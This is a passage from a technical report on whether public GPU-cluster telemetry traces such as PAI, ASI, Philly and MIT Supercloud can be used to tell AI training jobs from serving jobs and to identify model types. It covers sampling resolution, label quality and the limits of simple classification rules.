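Philly's real jobs show the same tendency. Those using 16 GPUs had a mean utilization of 43.7 percent when they ran on two servers, 40.9 percent on four and 28.6 percent on eight. Elsewhere, Jeon and colleagues give a mean of 34.3 percent for 16-GPU jobs that filled two servers, but the medians in the two places agree, so the discrepancy may be an error. These jobs trained different models with different batch sizes, so placement may not explain the whole decline. Utilization also varied much more within each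 group than between groups. On two servers, a tenth of the readings were above 91 percent, while half were below 44 percent.

Jobs that use no GPU can also lower the readings. Alibaba runs such jobs on ASI's GPU servers to use spare processor cores. They used more cores than the GPU jobs did on 80 percent of all servers, and on those servers the median SM utilization of training was 10 percent lower than elsewhere and the 90th percentile was 18 percent lower. On a PAI server, Weng and colleagues loaded processor cores that an advertising model's training job wasn't using, which slowed the training by up to 28 percent.

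Low GPU use is weak evidence that a model is small or a job unimportant. Weng and colleagues attribute much of the low GPU use on PAI to jobs that were waiting for CPUs. Three advertising models they profiled during inference spent about 80 percent of their time fetching and preparing data on CPUs and about 10 percent on GPU operations. A classifier can partly account for competition from other jobs on the same server if it is also given measurements of that server. The PAI release includes each server's CPU load and the average number of instances running alongside the one being classified.

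### Several jobs on one GPU

Philly gave every job exclusive use of its GPUs, but PAI let users request a fraction of one. An instance assigned half a GPU gets half of the memory but no guaranteed share of the SMs, which all instances on that GPU use as needed. Weng and colleagues estimate that sharing halved the number of GPUs the cluster needed.

An ordinary GPU counter measures the combined activity of everything running on the chip. If two jobs each run kernels 30 percent of the time, GPU utilization is 60 percent when their kernels never overlap and 30 percent when they always do. A training job and a small service on the same GPU would produce a reading that fits neither. PAI's table gives a separate GPU figure for each instance, but its documentation does not explain how the monitoring software divided a shared GPU's activity among instances.

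Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting only the instances that had a GPU to themselves. They can identify these because the release lists the server and GPU for each measurement and gives start and end times in another table. The resulting sample would be biased, however, because the instances that share GPUs are mostly those with light GPU use. Data from heavily used GPUs needs less filtering, since only 4.5 percent of GPUs at 95 percent utilization or more were running more than one instance.

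GPU sharing is rare in ASI, where fractional requests come almost entirely from small vision and recommendation models. Some newer NVIDIA GPUs can be split into as many as seven partitions, and DCGM then provides separate measurements for each partition as well as for the whole chip.

Matching errors can have a similar effect even when jobs don't share a GPU. MIT's servers have two GPUs each, which may belong to different users, and nvidia-smi does not record which job is using each GPU. Samsi and colleagues had to add the job numbers afterwards. A mistake at that step would attach one user's telemetry to another user's label.

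### What a classifier can learn at each resolution

The most distinctive pattern in training is the repeated iteration, and most public telemetry is too coarse to show it. Jeon and colleagues' ResNet-50 job on one server took roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per iteration, so a one-minute reading would cover at least a hundred iterations. Larger models take longer, and one with 123 billion parameters and batches of four million tokens would need about nine seconds per iteration on 2,048 A100s running at half their peak speed, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token.

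Recognizing a regular cycle takes at least two readings per cycle. With fewer, the cycle either disappears or shows up as a slower one that isn't there.

| Trace | GPU readings | Shortest regular cycle they can show |
|---|---|---|
| PAI | One average per instance | None |
| Philly | Every minute | 2 minutes |
| ASI | Every 20 seconds, as collected | 40 seconds |
| MIT Supercloud | Every 100 milliseconds | About 0.3 to 2 seconds |

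The shortest pattern visible in MIT's data is longer than its sampling rate suggests, because NVIDIA gives a sample period for GPU utilization of between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. Reading the counter every tenth of a second therefore mostly returns old values or, at best, heavily overlapping ones. The large model's nine-second iterations would still be easy to see at this resolution, but they would not be visible in ASI, even if the public files contain every reading that Alibaba took.

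From PAI, a classifier can learn an instance's average GPU use and peak memory use, but not whether the use was steady. Philly's one-minute readings can show a slow start, a long pause or a difference between day and night. ASI's 20-second readings can also show interruptions of about a minute, such as when a job stops to save or test its model. Neither set of readings can show the gradient exchange after each iteration.

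Researchers could use MIT's finer data to measure what the coarser traces have lost. The dataset's labelled jobs come with more than 17,000 GPU time series, which researchers have mainly used to identify kinds of model. They could average those series over 20 seconds, a minute and the whole job, train the same classifier on each version and compare accuracy. If accuracy barely fell with longer averaging, the classifier was probably relying on overall levels of use, which placement and neighbouring jobs disturb most.

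## Establishing what each job was

Researchers need correct labels to train a classifier and to measure its accuracy, but most public traces have few or none. The existing labels come from people who inspected jobs, researchers who ran known programs to record them, or users who described their own jobs.

### Inspecting jobs by hand

PAI's scheduler could not supply labels, so Weng and colleagues inspected the inputs of some tasks and noted the application. The release, *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020*, lists these applications in a field called `workload`, which is filled in for about 9 percent of instances. Its values include `ctr` for click-through rate prediction and `bert` for the language model.

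About 25 percent of the click-through instances performed training and the rest performed inference, so labelling them all as inference based on the name would mislabel about a quarter of them. The tagged instances are also unlikely to be a random sample, because Weng and colleagues chose particular applications to study. A classifier trained on them might do worse on the untagged 91 percent.

Task names are another clue to what a job was. According to the documentation, parameter servers (`ps`) and workers belong to training jobs, and an `evaluator` belongs to an inference job. An evaluator is weaker evidence of inference than a parameter server is of training, because a TensorFlow training job can also include an evaluator, which tests the model while the workers train it. Most jobs have only one task, though, and its name may be as general as `tensorflow`.

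### Running known programs

MIT Supercloud has the most dependable labels, because the dataset's makers ran the labelled jobs themselves. They used public implementations of well-known networks and labelled each job by hand as one of 26 variants. Samsi and colleagues reported 6,000 labelled jobs in 2021, but *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* reports 3,430 unique jobs, so anyone using the dataset may want to count the jobs in their own copy.

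A job's label can be correct without describing all of the job's data. The 3,430 labels cover more than 17,000 series of GPU readings, because every GPU in a job gets the job's label, even one that did little work. The label also covers the whole run, including the first minute, when the job may only be loading data, which looks much the same for every network. The challenge paper suggests this is one reason most of its classifiers did worst on that minute.

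Labelling stretches of time would avoid this. *TRACE artifact*, a 2026 release of code and results from a study of how auditors could detect large training runs, takes this approach. Its software runs a schedule of known workloads on a real cluster and records the start, end and label of each.

The release also contains 20,284 artificial cases, whose labels are much weaker because they restate the constants that the detection program tests against. According to the documentation, agreement between the labels and the program therefore measures internal consistency, not detection. Labelling a real trace by rule creates the same problem. If a researcher labelled every PAI job on more than 100 GPUs as training, a classifier would learn to count GPUs and would score almost perfectly.

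### Asking the user

ASI has 14 million jobs, too many to inspect by hand. Li and colleagues describe its job and model types as "user-provided application metadata", so each label depends on how a user understood the categories. Some jobs fit more than one category. A programmer who starts an overnight training run from an interactive session may leave it under "development", and a training job may pause to evaluate its model. One of the five model types, "Dev", is for models under development, so it identifies a model's stage but not its kind.

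Acme's labels have a similar gap. Its job table has a field for the type of work, but one possible value is `Other`. All four example rows in Shanghai AI Lab's documentation have that value, including two jobs on 64 GPUs.

Even a few wrong labels distort a classifier's measured score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 jobs are training and that users mislabel 3 percent of each class. The jobs labeled "training" would then include 194 real training jobs and 24 others. A perfect classifier would flag all 200 real training jobs. Scored against the labels, it would have a precision of 97 percent but a recall of only 89 percent, because it correctly did not flag the 24 others.

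Users also adjust what they declare when it benefits them. Most computing centres kill jobs that exceed their requested time, and Samsi and colleagues note that this can lead users to request more than they need. In ASI, low-priority jobs are cheaper, but users choose priority separately from job type. Labelling a training job "offline inference" would not by itself lower the bill, so users probably had little reason to lie about the type.

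Developers would have a reason to mislabel their jobs if the label triggered a legal duty. A developer who wanted to avoid a rule on training could declare the work as inference, so the labels would be least reliable for the jobs the regulator was looking for. A classifier trained on these declarations would learn to classify hidden training as inference, and its output would then reinforce the false labels.

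It is better to treat an inspected party's declaration as a claim to test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compares a declared inference workload with the power draw of the whole facility, which doesn't require trusting the operator. A cloud provider can also see how many AI chips a customer requests and the network between them, which Heim and colleagues regard as strongly suggestive of the intended work. A customer can easily misstate a job's purpose but still needs the hardware to run it.

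### Spreading one label over repeated jobs

Inspection would go much further if one inspected job could stand for many. PAI gives every submission a new ID and name, so neither can reveal that a job has run before. Weng and colleagues used the inputs that stay the same:

1. They took each task's entry script (the program that starts it), its command-line parameters, and the places it reads data from and writes data to.
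2. They put this information through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string. Identical inputs give the same string, and inputs that differ even slightly give unrelated ones.
3. They stored the string as the task's group tag.
4. They treated tasks with the same tag as repeats of one another.

If the figure of 65 percent for tasks that ran at least five times counts each submission separately, it covers about 780,000 tasks in at most 156,000 groups. Someone at Alibaba could label them all by inspecting one task from each group.

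Outsiders can't do this, because the public files contain the tag but not the script. They can still use the released evidence about one job to classify others in its group. If one job has a recorded mini-batch time, a sign of training, the others were probably training too. The method works equally well for routine inference. Weng and colleagues show three tasks that regularly ran BERT on requests that had built up since the previous run, and their running times were stable.

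The group tag might also help to link the separate jobs of a training run that failed and was restarted, which isn't possible with Acme's job table. The jobs would share a tag if the engineers restarted the run with the same inputs, but not if they added the location of the last saved model as a parameter.

Jobs with the same hashed inputs may still do different work. A script may read a setting such as "train" or "evaluate" from a file that the hash doesn't cover, so training and evaluation runs would share a tag. A user may also rewrite a script without renaming it. The tag would change if Alibaba hashed the script's contents, but not if it hashed only the name, and the documentation doesn't specify which it did.

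Runs of the same job could also get different tags. A daily job that reads from a folder named after the date would get a new tag every day unless Alibaba removed the date before hashing. The documentation refers to "similar" inputs, which suggests Alibaba did some clean-up of this kind, since a hash alone matches only identical inputs.

If the inspected job is mislabeled, its whole group gets the wrong label. Even when the label is correct, five hundred copies of it add little variety to the training data, because they all describe the same work. The method helps least with tasks that ran only once or twice, which probably include many of the large training runs a regulator would want to find.

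### Predicting a job's duration from its metadata

If group tags and usernames reflect what a job does, they should predict how it behaves. Weng and colleagues tested this on running time. They used a decision tree, which applies a series of checks to a task's group tag, username and requested resources to predict how long it will run. They kept only tasks that recurred at least five times, trained the tree on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest.

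The predicted duration was within 25 percent of the true duration for 78 percent of instances. The group tag improved accuracy the most.

A hash has no meaning, so the tag can only have helped where the tree had been trained on other tasks from the same group. The result is good evidence that repeated tasks behave alike, which supports applying a known label to the rest of a group, but it is no evidence that metadata can identify a job new to the cluster. Predicting a job's duration also doesn't reveal its purpose, since a nightly training job and a nightly inference job can be equally predictable. *ATLAS*, a cleaned version of the PAI data presented at ICLR in 2026, provides a public benchmark for this kind of prediction, again with running times as the correct answers.

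SenseTime's scheduler also had the names that users gave their jobs. Hu and colleagues combined two estimates of a new job's duration. One came from the history of similar jobs:

- For a new user, it was the average duration of all earlier jobs with the same number of GPUs.
- For a known user with an unfamiliar job name, it was the average for that user's own jobs with the same number of GPUs.
- For a known user with a familiar name, it was an average over that user's similarly named jobs, with recent ones counting most.

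Names were compared by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one name into another. The invented names `resnet_lr01` and `resnet_lr02` are one edit apart and probably belong to two versions of the same experiment. But `run1` and `run2` are also one edit apart and could belong to unrelated experiments.

The other estimate came from gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. These used the user, team, job name, requested hardware and submission time. The scheduler then ranked jobs by expected GPU time,

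$$N\,(\lambda P_R + (1-\lambda) P_M),$$

where $N$ is the number of GPUs, $P_R$ the estimate from history, $P_M$ the estimate from the trees and $\lambda$ the weight given to history. Jobs with the lowest expected GPU time went first.

Hu and colleagues trained the trees on jobs from April to August 2020 and simulated the scheduler on jobs from September. They compared the scheduler with running jobs in order of arrival and with running the shortest jobs first, using each job's true duration. The table gives the average time in hours from submission to completion. The first four rows are for SenseTime's clusters.

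| Cluster | Order of arrival | Predicted GPU time | True duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 18.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Earth | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Saturn | 15.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Uranus | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Philly | 23.9 | 10.4 | 9.5 |

Scheduling jobs by predictions could outperform scheduling them by true durations on Venus because the two methods ranked jobs differently. Sorting by duration alone lets a short job on many GPUs delay many small ones.

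These results are weaker evidence for the usefulness of job names than they look. Microsoft released no job names for Philly, so Hu and colleagues generated its priorities at random, with errors distributed like those in Helios. The simulated scheduler still did nearly as well as it did with true durations. A scheduler evidently needs only a rough ordering of jobs, so it can greatly reduce waiting time without accurate predictions of individual jobs or knowledge of their purpose.

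### Reading the code

A job's source code and logs should reveal more about it than its name does. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* describes SchedMate, which uses a language model to extract from a job's files the name of the job's model, its task, the dataset and the planned number of training steps. SchedMate then finds past jobs with similar descriptions and averages their durations.

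On the Mars trace, with 500 language-model training jobs, 85.7 percent of SchedMate's duration estimates had an error below 100 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for an older estimator that used only metadata such as usernames and job names. This threshold is very loose. If the error is relative to the true duration, as is usual, any underestimate passes, even a guess of one second for a job that ran for a week. The number of estimates also rises sharply as the error approaches 100 percent, according to the paper. The comparison mainly shows that the older estimator often guessed more than twice the true duration.

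The extracted descriptions may be more useful as labels than as predictors of duration. However, they record what a user intended to run, which can differ from what happened. Up to half of jobs in production end early, so a job planned for 80,000 training steps may not complete them. The job's log is better evidence of what happened, if the program printed its progress. All the Mars jobs came from one codebase, so these results can't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar code.

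### What anonymization removes

Before publishing a trace, operators take out much of the information that would help to label it.

| Trace | Missing from the public files | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud | Job names, working directories, original user and server names | Links between a job's records in different files |
| PAI | Original names and dates, exact models of older GPUs | Hour and weekday, group tags |
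| ASI | Detailed priority levels, names of non-NVIDIA GPUs | Job types and model types |
| Acme | Job names, original usernames | Which jobs had the same user |
| Lingjun | Original user, tenant and cluster IDs | Model names, servers' positions in the network |

Even when a trace includes a job's model name, readers may learn little about the job. A name such as GPT covers models of very different sizes, and Alibaba notes that it does not know the settings of the jobs in its Lingjun trace.

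Samsi and colleagues deleted job names from the MIT data and hashed the user, job and server identifiers. They added a secret string to each identifier before hashing it, since otherwise anyone with a list of likely usernames could hash them and look for matches. They used the same hash for an identifier everywhere it appeared, so a researcher can still connect a job's scheduler record to its GPU readings.

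Hashing preserves whether two values are identical but not whether they are similar. The hashes of `resnet_lr01` and `resnet_lr02` are unrelated, so the Helios method of matching similar names would fail on hashed ones. An operator could avoid this by grouping similar names and publishing only the group numbers, as Alibaba did when it published group tags in place of scripts.

*TRACE artifact* omits a cloud provider's account records because rare hardware, timestamps, network layout and costs could together identify a customer even with names removed. It also omits the raw readings from its cluster run, because the operator had agreed to the study but not to publication. The largest training jobs are probably the easiest to recognize, because few organizations can use thousands of GPUs at once and a company's announcement of a new model gives a rough date to look for.

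Access to code and logs would be more intrusive. An example in the SchedMate paper lists a model's design, dataset, batch size, learning rate and number of training steps. These details would answer most questions about the job, but a commercial developer may consider them trade secrets. Logs and scripts can also contain personal data or passwords. Heim and colleagues note that it would be unusual for a provider to collect even some hardware telemetry on an individual customer.

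An operator could extract labels internally and publish only the labels. Microsoft, SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory already have the code and logs of every job on their clusters, according to the SchedMate paper. SchedMate's language model is small enough to run on one local GPU and takes about nine seconds per job. At that rate, one GPU could process all 470,497 GPU jobs in the Acme release in seven weeks, and no code would leave the cluster. This would produce labels for research with little computing time, but a regulator investigating the operator would still have to trust it to run the extraction honestly.

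## Telling training from serving

ASI provides the best public evidence on which signals separate training from serving, because it labels both kinds of job in the same cluster. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) takes its job types and model types from the released files, which shows that the files include the labels. The comparison below uses the figures and descriptions in Li and colleagues.

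| | Training | Online inference | Offline inference | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM utilization over time | Steady day and night | Higher by day | Drops at weekends | Not described |
| SM utilization, level | Highest | Median 6% | Very different from online inference | Lowest |
| Run time of a task | Similar to online inference | Similar to training | Shorter | Longest |
| Share at high priority | 94.1% | 99.6% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
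| CPU cores requested per GPU, median | 11 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Network traffic of servers running only this type | Highest | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Li and colleagues plot most of these distributions as curves and don't state how many jobs of one type fall within the range of another, but the medians and a few related figures show where the overlap must be large.

### Daily rhythm

In ASI, the SM utilization of online inference rose during the day and fell at night, while training had no such cycle because its iterations keep GPUs busy day and night. The number of GPUs requested can't be used the same way to tell them apart, because users requested substantially more GPUs by day for both kinds of work.

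The daily cycle is much harder to find in a single job. The median ASI job ran for five hours, and 90 percent of high-priority tasks, which include nearly all online inference, ended within 24 hours. A task that short can't show the cycle repeating, so a researcher would first have to link the successive tasks of one service.

A heavily loaded service may also have little daily rhythm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year at a small data centre serving a language model, using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure. Power followed a clear daily cycle when average server use was moderate. At 80 percent, the cycle was weaker because the servers were often at their limit. A second simulated data centre, which ran only training and fine-tuning, also had a daily cycle. Its job times came largely from Acme, and submissions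 picked up after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. A daily cycle in a whole building's power readings is therefore poor evidence of serving.

Alibaba also lends out idle GPUs, which complicates the pattern further. A department can put a high-priority service on standby, freeing its GPUs for low-priority jobs until the service resumes. Standby capacity can reach 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs use about 90 percent of it on average. Telemetry from one of these GPUs could show steady activity all night while its usual service is on standby, so readings have to be tracked by job rather than by GPU.

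Whether a workload has a daily cycle depends on where the work comes from. A service that answers other programs, or customers in many time zones, may not have one. A batch job that starts every midnight does, even though it isn't a service.

### How busy the GPUs are

Median SM utilization for online inference is low overall but varies widely between models. Tasks serving Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, had a median of 26 percent. Li and colleagues report that this is 2.7 times the median for click-through models and 9.6 times the median for BERT, which implies medians of about 10 and 3 percent. A rule that treated everything above 25 percent as training would misclassify more than half of the Qwen serving tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a figure of 5 percent for generative services as a group, and they don't explain why Qwen's is so much higher.

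Training and serving differ partly in their computation. A language model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory again. In 16-bit arithmetic, a parameter takes two bytes and needs about two FLOP per token. A GPU generating replies to $b$ requests at once therefore performs roughly $b$ FLOP for every byte it reads, ignoring other memory traffic. The NVIDIA H20 can perform $148 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP and read $4 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second, or 37 FLOP per byte. With fewer than about 37 simultaneous requests, its computing units wait for memory. Training passes thousands of tokens through the model each time, so memory speed rarely limits it in this way.

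A reading as low as 5 percent more likely comes from a shortage of requests than from waiting for memory, because standard SM counters treat a unit that is waiting for data as active. Alibaba's users told Li and colleagues that they reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks, failures and special events. So serving utilization is low partly because Alibaba's departments choose to hold spare capacity, and a company with fewer GPUs to spare would probably run its services at higher utilization.

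GPU memory use is not much better as a signal, because it separates large models from small ones more clearly than it separates training from serving. Training has to store gradients and intermediate results, but serving can also use a lot of memory. Generative services in ASI used 94 percent of their GPU memory, partly because serving software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Services running conventional networks used 20 percent.

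### Duration, priority and requested CPUs

Duration barely helps distinguish training from serving, because training and online-inference tasks in ASI ran for comparable times. Training times also varied widely, from thousands of hours for models trained from scratch to far less for fine-tuning.

A job's priority can be used to rule out most offline inference, but it doesn't separate training from online inference. If the published percentages all count the same unit of work, ASI's high-priority work was about 71 percent online inference and 24 percent training. Low-priority work was 94 percent offline inference.

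This division depends heavily on the discount that Alibaba gives to jobs it may interrupt. An overnight evaluation can usually be interrupted, unlike a service that people are using. Training could run at either priority, because it can resume from its last saved state. A larger discount might move much of the training to low priority without changing the computation.

Requested CPU cores per GPU look more promising, with medians of 11 for training, 8 for online inference and 4 for offline inference. But requests also vary with the kind of model. Among online-inference tasks, the median request per task was 24 cores for click-through models, 8 for BERT and 4 for Qwen. The offline-inference figure may therefore be low because nearly all offline inference runs generative models. If these online tasks use one GPU each, a typical click-through task requests over twice as many cores per GPU as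 a typical training job, and a typical Qwen task requests fewer than half as many.

The ratio also depends on the type of server and on how much users over-request. At Alibaba, an eight-GPU H20 server may have 24 cores per GPU, while a server with a single A10 may have 128, and Alibaba caps requests by server type. Users also request far more cores than they need. On PAI, the median instance requested 6 virtual cores and used 1.4.

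### Advertising models on PAI

On PAI, a quarter of the instances running click-through models are training and the rest are performing inference, so the two can be compared within one kind of model. Weng and colleagues found low GPU use in both groups, with more than 75 percent of instances using less than a tenth of a GPU. A rule that classified jobs with low GPU use as serving would therefore label most of the inference correctly but misclassify much of the training.

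CPU use separated the groups better. Inference instances used more CPU because they had to process a large, continuous stream of data. The ASI medians suggest the opposite, with training requesting more CPUs per GPU than online inference. However, the PAI result measures actual use by a single kind of model, while the ASI medians cover requests across all kinds. Even so, a classifier that learned from ASI to associate CPUs with training could mistake PAI's advertising inference jobs for training, and the reverse.

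Other training jobs on PAI also made little use of GPUs. For models that learn from graphs, such as networks of customers and products, preparing the data on CPUs took 30 to 90 percent of each training iteration. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, most instances ran simulations on CPUs. The largest such task had over 1,000 instances, each requesting a twentieth of a GPU. Its instances would look like many small, mostly idle services from the GPU readings alone.

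### Network traffic and power

In ASI, the servers that ran only training had the most network traffic, as one would expect from the exchange of gradients. This signal comes from the computation itself, but it depends on the job's size, because a training job that fits on one server has no gradients to send to others.

Serving is also starting to use the network more. In ASI, a growing number of language-model services use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate replies, and pass intermediate results between them. The average daily number of GPUs in such services grew from 1,041 to 3,841 over the trace period. Heavy traffic may therefore become weaker evidence of training, although its timing could still differ, because training exchanges data in a regular cycle while a service transfers data when requests arrive.

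Power draw can reveal the same cycle. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) compares a large cloud provider's language-model training clusters with its clusters for interactive inference. It reports power figures as percentages of the power capacity provided to the clusters.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 97% | 79% |
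| Largest rise within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |

Patel and colleagues also measured eight A100s while fine-tuning three language models. An iteration of RoBERTa, a relatively small model, took about a second. Power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes, then fell further at the end of the iteration as the GPUs waited for one another. At that point the GPUs still drew 75 percent of their rated power with RoBERTa, but 50 percent with GPT-NeoX and only 20 percent, the level of an idle GPU, with Flan-T5. A detector that looked for deep dips could therefore miss some training.

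The GPUs running a single large training job dip in power at the same time, so their dips add up across the cluster. Inference servers receive requests at different times, so their peaks and dips mostly cancel out. For 40 servers with independent swings of equal size, the typical swing in total power, as a percentage of the average, is $1/\sqrt{40}$, or about a sixth, of a single server's. If the swings were synchronized, the percentage would be the same as for a single server.

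The contrast is much less clear on a single server, where Patel and colleagues found similar power peaks for training and inference. Processing a prompt can push a GPU to its rated power or beyond, while generating the reply uses less power.

Average power is also an unreliable guide to whether a job is training or serving. Vercellino and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on a server with four H100s. The server drew about 2.8 kilowatts both when it answered a steady 25 prompts per second and when it processed a large batch with no user waiting. Training an image generator on 16 such servers drew between 12 and 48 kilowatts, or 0.75 to 3 per server. In their simulations, the inference data centre peaked at 80 percent of rated power and the training one at 73 percent, whereas in Patel and colleagues' clusters training peaked higher. The simulated training centre ran only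 two benchmark workloads, one of which processed a single example per GPU at a time, so its lower peak may not be representative of well-tuned production training.

Training's load varies more than serving's over seconds but less over a day. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes training sites as volatile and inference sites as smooth, with demand that follows their users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly constant industrial load when viewed hour by hour. Someone with only hourly readings should look for serving's daily cycle, because training's swings will have averaged out.

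Operators have reasons to remove those swings, which strain the electricity supply. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists software that adds work at quiet moments, GPU firmware that limits how fast power changes, and batteries in the server racks. Batteries would flatten the readings from a meter outside the rack but not those from sensors on the GPUs. The software and firmware would flatten both.

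None of the six main traces lets researchers test the power signal on both training and serving jobs in production. MIT Supercloud and Acme have power readings but no labelled serving jobs, while ASI labels serving jobs but lacks power readings.

### Batch inference

Offline inference is the work most likely to be mistaken for training, because it can also keep GPUs steadily busy. Its large batches also reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for memory, which removes one difference between generating text and training. In ASI, offline inference made up slightly more of the workload than training did, so a classifier that recognized all the training but also labeled all the offline inference as training would have a precision of at most 47 percent.

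ASI's data contain several clues for telling training and inference apart, but most depend on local conditions. Offline inference ran at low priority because of the discount. Its utilization fell at weekends, presumably because fewer engineers were starting evaluations. Its tasks were shorter than training tasks, but a company could use offline inference to generate data for weeks. On PAI, users could schedule batch jobs to recur at intervals from minutes to days.

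The more durable difference is that batch inference has no gradients to exchange. Twenty copies of a model can each process their own share of the data without waiting for the others, so a large batch job should lack the coordinated dips of a large training job. This test fails for a model so large that several servers have to run each copy together. It also needs readings about every second, and Alibaba sampled ASI only every 20 seconds.

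### A simple rule applied to four jobs

Suppose that a researcher with 20-second readings of SM utilization writes the following rule:

1. If a job ran for at least two days and its average utilization at night was less than half of its daytime average, call it serving.
2. If not, and its overall average was at least 30 percent, call it training.
3. Call everything else serving.

The table applies the rule to four invented jobs.

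| Job | GPUs | Run time | SM utilization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model | 512 | 9 days | 55% day and night | Training, correct |
| Serving a chatbot | 64 | 30 days | 30% by day, 10% at night | Serving, correct |
| Evaluating a model on a batch of questions | 32 | 5 hours | 60% | Training, wrong |
| Training a small recommendation model | 1 | 6 hours | 7% | Serving, wrong |

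The evaluation job is too short to meet the first step's criterion, and it keeps the GPU too busy to meet the third's. The recommendation model spends most of its time waiting for CPUs to prepare data, so its GPU use is as low as that of a typical service.

The rule misclassifies two of the four jobs, but they used only 166 of about 157,000 GPU-hours, so its accuracy weighted by GPU time is 99.9 percent. This figure depends on the job sizes chosen for the example, because the rule ignores how many GPUs a job uses. The rule would misclassify a batch job that generated text on 512 GPUs for nine days in the same way as the evaluation, and adding that job would lower the weighted accuracy to about 59 percent.

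The obvious fixes cause other errors. Classifying all low-priority jobs as offline inference would probably classify the evaluation at Alibaba correctly, but it would misclassify the 5.9 percent of training that runs at low priority and would not help on a cluster with no discount. Lowering the threshold in the second step to 5 percent would classify the recommendation model correctly. But at least half of ASI's online inference has an SM utilization of 6 percent or more, and any of those tasks that ended within two days would then count as training.

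Adding CPU requests doesn't fix the rule either. If the recommendation model requested 12 cores per GPU, a rule that assigned quiet jobs with more than 10 cores to training would classify it correctly, but would also label a click-through service that requested 24 as training.

A better option is to add "unclear" as a possible answer for jobs that ran less than two days. This would leave most of ASI's jobs unclassified, since most end within a day. That may be acceptable to someone looking for large training runs, if they first link the short jobs that belong to one interrupted run. Adding "unclear" would not help with the nine-day batch job.

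### Classifiers built on production traces

No published study appears to have trained a classifier to separate training from serving on PAI, ASI or any other production trace. Several have used the same data to predict other things. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* uses the job type as one of its model's nine inputs, along with priority, requested GPUs and duration. On PAI, *ATLAS* predicts how long jobs will run, and *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) predicts their outcomes from configuration details and the first five minutes of measurements. This last design would also suit separating training from serving, because an early answer is useful while a job is still running. But five minutes would be too short to show a daily rhythm, and in Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, loading the model and data took the first three minutes.

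*LLMPrism* (2025) comes closer to the question, using network traffic from a production platform where the operator could see only which machines each customer had rented. GPUs in the same training job communicate with one another and not with those in other jobs, so LLMPrism groups GPUs that exchange data within a short window, such as a minute, and treats each group as a job. But it assumes that the platform is running training. GPUs serving a language model across several machines would also form a group, so the method can identify which GPUs share a job but not whether that job is training or serving.

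The classifiers that separate training from inference, such as the one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), use recordings made for the purpose. No study has yet separated the two in a production trace, because PAI has both kinds of work but no general label for them, and Alibaba published its paper on ASI, which has labels, only in July 2026. A researcher could now train one classifier on all of ASI's recorded fields and another on utilization alone. The difference between their scores would show how much of the first classifier's apparent success came from Alibaba's priorities and request habits.

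## Identifying the kind of model

MIT Supercloud's labelled jobs let researchers test how well classifiers can use telemetry to identify the kind of model a job is training. In 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* released fixed training and test sets from those jobs and reported the accuracy of several standard classifiers. The best one identified the network design correctly 93 percent of the time, and a later method exceeded 95 percent. A classifier would probably do worse on new jobs, largely because of how the researchers split the data into training and test sets.

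### The MIT challenge

A classifier in the challenge gets about one minute of readings from one GPU and must choose among 26 network designs, many of which are variants of one another.

| Family | Input | Variants | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Images | 9 | 1,431 |
| VGG | Images | 3 | 560 |
| Inception | Images | 2 | 484 |
| ResNet | Images | 6 | 464 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Text | 2 | 361 |
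| DimeNet, SchNet, PNA and NNConv | Graphs | 4 | 131 |

The published tables list 172 DistilBERT jobs in one place and 241 in another. This report uses 172, which brings the total to within one job of the stated 3,430.

Jobs ran for different lengths of time, but most classifiers need inputs of a fixed size. The challenge therefore uses a 60-second window from each GPU's readings and leaves out jobs that ran for less than about a minute. It provides seven versions of the data: one with the first minute of each job, one with the middle minute and five with a minute chosen at random. Each window has 540 readings from each of seven sensors, which measure GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power. Free and used memory add up to roughly the GPU's total memory, so those two sensors provide nearly the same information.

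A window therefore contains 3,780 numbers, which the researchers condensed in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with between 28 and 512 weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. The other method arranges the window as a matrix $M$ with 540 rows and seven columns and computes $M^\top M$, which has 28 distinct entries, one for each pair of sensors, including each sensor paired with itself. The paper calls these entries covariances, which measure how two readings vary together. But the formula does not subtract each window's average, so the entries also depend on how high the readings were.

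The table gives the main classifiers' accuracy in percent. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, a support vector machine (SVM) draws boundaries between classes, and an LSTM is a neural network that processes readings in order.

| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, covariances | 81.8 | 93.0 | 90.0–90.9 |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.2 | 89.8 | 85.6–86.7 |
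| SVM, PCA | 82.1 | 80.8 | 75.3–76.8 |
| SVM, covariances | 67.2 | 73.2 | 70.6–71.7 |
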